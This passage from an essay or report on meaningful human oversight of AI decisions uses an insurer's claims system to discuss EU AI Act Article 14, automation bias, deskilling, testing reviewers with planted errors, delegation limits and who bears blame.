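The reasons in a case, once weighed, may also fail to favour a single decision, as Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. One experienced handler might deduct €300 for the old damage to the customer's cabinet door and another €200, and neither would be wrong. A system that deducts €300 then makes a choice that the reasons don't require. The insurer could settle such cases with a published rule, or let a person choose and explain the choice.

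Tracing requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. This person need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because he decided to drink beforehand. A manager who is asleep when the system underpays 300 customers can be responsible because she launched it without testing it properly.

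One person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The insurer would have the same gap if its supplier's engineers knew that the model confuses old stains with new leaks, but the claims director had seen only the sales presentation. Kozlovski adds that naming someone as responsible is not enough, because that person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act. The claims director should therefore know the test results, including the problem with stains, and be able to halt the system.

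### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the 2024 text, reproduced in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
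- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Under Article 26, deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

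The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that other EU laws already regulate. A system in service before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore install hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as its design does not change significantly.

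The insurer's claims system probably falls outside Article 14, since the Act's list omits water damage claims. But insurance law still applies to it. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, includes human oversight in its guidance on insurers' use of AI. When EIOPA consulted on a draft, the European actuaries' association AAE (2025) warned that automated claims handling may also pose significant risks.

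An organisation could formally satisfy much of Article 14 without improving anyone's oversight. An auditor can confirm that handlers have heard about automation bias, but knowing about a bias does not stop people from having it. In an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, gave the example of a company that hands an employee two sheets of paper about bias and errors. He said the company would have to test her afterwards to find out whether the instructions work.

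### What an overseer needs

Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. They list lack of time separately, as a fault in the workflow. For the insurer, these conditions come down to five things:

1. Information. The handler can see the whole file, including photographs that the system did not select.
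2. Time. She has enough of it to read the file, and a payment waits until she has finished.
3. Skill. She can judge a claim herself and knows which mistakes the system tends to make.
4. Authority. She can change the result without asking the manager who wants the system to succeed.
5. A reason to intervene. She loses nothing by overruling the system, and the insurer values the errors she finds.

Human reviewers need skill, authority, time and the right incentives, and a shortage of one can make the others useless. A skilled claims handler with full authority still approves wrong payments if she has 72 seconds for each file. A handler with plenty of time will soon stop looking for errors if her bonus depends on how many claims she closes.

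### How often people miss the machine's mistakes

Many laws assume that a person will catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and then submit the plan to public review. Green compared the policies with existing research and did not test any overseers, so his review cannot show that every form of oversight fails, but it does justify putting the burden of proof on the agency.

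Automation bias can be strong among specialists. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in 82 per cent of cases when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

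Experience reduced the effect but did not come close to removing it. The experiment was small, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The suggestions they received were also wrong far more often than those of a good commercial system. This makes the result more worrying, because people usually trust a machine more when it is rarely wrong.

Training in AI does not solve the problem either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from a large language model. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. Average scores were 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second, even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice. With so few doctors and cases, the size of the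 gap is uncertain, and the trial did not include doctors who worked without AI.

### Losing skill as the system improves

Endoscopists in Poland may have become worse at finding growths without AI after they began to use it regularly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI software to highlight polyps during colonoscopies. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

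A fall of six percentage points means 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000. But the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point out adenomas. The result doesn't prove that AI erodes skill, but it is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without it.

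The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when the machine fails, so the operator faces the hardest cases with the least practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies this to AI and argues that better systems can weaken oversight, because people practise less as the system does more. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing when a clause is missing.

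Results can improve even when oversight weakens. Suppose an insurer's system gets 4 per cent of claims wrong and its reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors, so 1.2 per cent of claims end up wrong (all figures are illustrative). A better version gets only 1 per cent wrong, but the reviewers are out of practice and catch only 30 per cent of the errors, so 0.7 per cent of claims end up wrong. If the new version had only halved the error rate to 2 per cent, 1.4 per cent would have ended up wrong, and customers would have been better off with the old one. The insurer can't tell whether a new version has improved results unless it measures how many errors its reviewers catch as well as how many its system makes.

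### Which remedies work

Regular unaided work is the most direct way to keep a skill. The World Economic Forum's article compares it to the hours that pilots must fly without autopilot, but offers no data on how much is enough. A laboratory experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gives some support. Volunteers operated a flight simulator while automation monitored the engines, and those who took over the monitoring for ten minutes midway through were better at noticing the automation's failures afterwards. This shows an effect on attention within a session, but not on skill over years.

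Claims from customers who opt out of AI may already give the insurer's reviewers the practice they need, because a person must decide those claims. If 3,000 customers a year opt out and the insurer has 20 handlers, each can decide 150 claims a year from scratch, or about three a week, and review the AI's decisions the rest of the time (these figures are also illustrative). If the insurer gives all the opt-out claims to a separate team, its reviewers don't get this practice.

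Rotation is mainly a remedy for tiredness. People who watch for rare events get worse at it within about half an hour, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that deployers should give overseers active tasks instead of expecting them to watch. Moving a claims handler from reviewing water claims to reviewing fire claims would break the monotony but give her no practice in deciding, so she should alternate between reviewing claims and deciding them unaided.

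The evidence is better for asking people to think before they rely on the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its answer, while others had to wait for the answer or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than simply explaining the AI's reasoning did, but people still relied on some wrong answers. People also tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

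Deciding first takes almost as long as doing the work without AI, so the insurer could not do it for every claim. It makes sense for rejections, where a mistake does the most harm. Htin mentions a similar arrangement for judges, who would write down their reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score and then reconcile the two if they differ.

Reviewers may also do better with fewer and harder cases. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images that resembled luggage scans. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools, but when only one in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent. Errors are just as rare for a handler who reviews 1,000 decisions containing ten errors. If the insurer sends her only the 100 most doubtful decisions, and these contain eight of the errors, she has more time for each and more reason to expect a mistake.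 But she never sees the other two errors, which are in decisions the system was confident about, so the insurer should also send her a random sample of confident decisions.

A version of this worked well in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared this with standard reading by two radiologists among almost 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. False alarms were about equally common.

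The trial shows that, in a well-designed process, people and AI can do better together than people alone. It did not test the AI alone, and some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. The insurer can learn little from the trial about its own handlers, who have much less training than radiologists and no second reader for doubtful cases.

Such gains are not guaranteed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone did better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI did better than people. A plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.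 This supports keeping the insurer's handlers for the kinds of claim they judge better than the system does.

### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

The insurer can find out how many errors a reviewer catches by planting some. Airports do this when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. An insurer could proceed as follows (all figures are illustrative):

1. Choose 30 old claims with known outcomes and give each a wrong decision of a kind that matters, such as a payment under the wrong policy clause or a rejection that ignores a plumber's report.
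2. Make sure that experienced handlers agree the decisions are wrong. A deduction of €300 where another handler would take off €200 is not a fair test.
3. Mix them with 570 ordinary decisions over about three months, so that the reviewer sees ten claims a day. She knows that the insurer plants errors but not where.
4. Block the planted decisions from reaching customers, whatever she does with them.
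5. Count the planted errors she catches, and have a colleague check a sample of the other decisions she changes. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 30.

Suppose she catches 21 of the 30, or 70 per cent. Her true rate could be quite different, because 30 is a small number. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

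Here *p* is the share she caught (0.7), *n* is the number of planted errors (30), and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The middle of the interval is 0.68 and the margin is 0.16, so her true rate is probably between 52 and 83 per cent. If she had caught 210 of 300, the interval would have narrowed to about 65 to 75 per cent. The insurer could get more data by testing several reviewers, but averaging their results might hide one who catches very few errors.

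Knowing which kinds of errors the reviewer misses can be more useful than knowing the total. If she caught 14 of 15 errors about policy clauses but only 7 of 15 about photographs, she may need larger images or training in recognising old water damage. Two people who each miss 30 per cent of errors would together miss only 9 per cent if their mistakes were independent. A second reviewer would help less than that here, because both people see the same blurred photograph and the same suggestion from the system.

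The test probably overstates how well she catches errors in her normal work. Planted errors make up 5 per cent of the decisions she sees, and if real errors are rarer, she will expect fewer outside the test and miss more. Knowing about the test may also make her more careful. The insurer can reduce both effects by planting a few errors throughout the year instead of many at once. It should also repeat the test after each major software update, because a new version may make mistakes she has never seen.

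### How much the insurer may delegate

The insurer can use the result to limit how many decisions it hands over. Suppose its system gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong and the insurer, given the likely losses, can accept at most 30 uncaught errors a year. Without a reviewer, it could delegate 3,000 decisions a year. With a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors, it could delegate 10,000, because 100 would be wrong and she would miss 30. But if she catches only 52 per cent, the bottom of the interval, the limit is 6,250.

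The insurer should use the lower figure until it has tested more, since customers would be harmed if the higher one proved too optimistic. It should also agree in advance to delegate less if a later test goes badly.

The insurer should not delegate decisions to AI when the harm can't be undone, because a reviewer who may miss almost half of the errors isn't enough protection. Someone in a flooded flat whose claim is rejected may have to move out weeks before anyone corrects the mistake. Human review has the same weakness, on a smaller scale, when the customer uses her own AI assistant. If she approves its actions on her phone between meetings, she won't catch many errors, and a spending cap protects her better.

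### Who takes the blame

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares it to a human operator who takes the blame when a machine fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charges.

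Htin attributes the driver's distraction to the vigilance decrement and says that she became a "liability sponge" for the failures of the design. This excuses her too easily, because boredom did not force her to watch a show. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that usually drove itself well, and US accident investigators criticised the company for doing too little about the complacency that such work produces. Blaming the driver alone would leave other companies free to design the same job.

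Htin also describes social workers who use software to predict risks to children. If they overrule it and a child comes to harm, people blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for the discrimination. An employee in this position learns to do whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, which usually means agreeing with the software.

A claims handler could end up in the same position. The insurer knows from the planted errors that she misses about three in ten, even when she is trying. If it disciplines her for missing a real error, it punishes her for a failure rate it knew about and accepted. She should answer for approving files she did not open, provided she had time to open them. The claims director, who saw the test results and decided how many claims to delegate, should answer for the rest.
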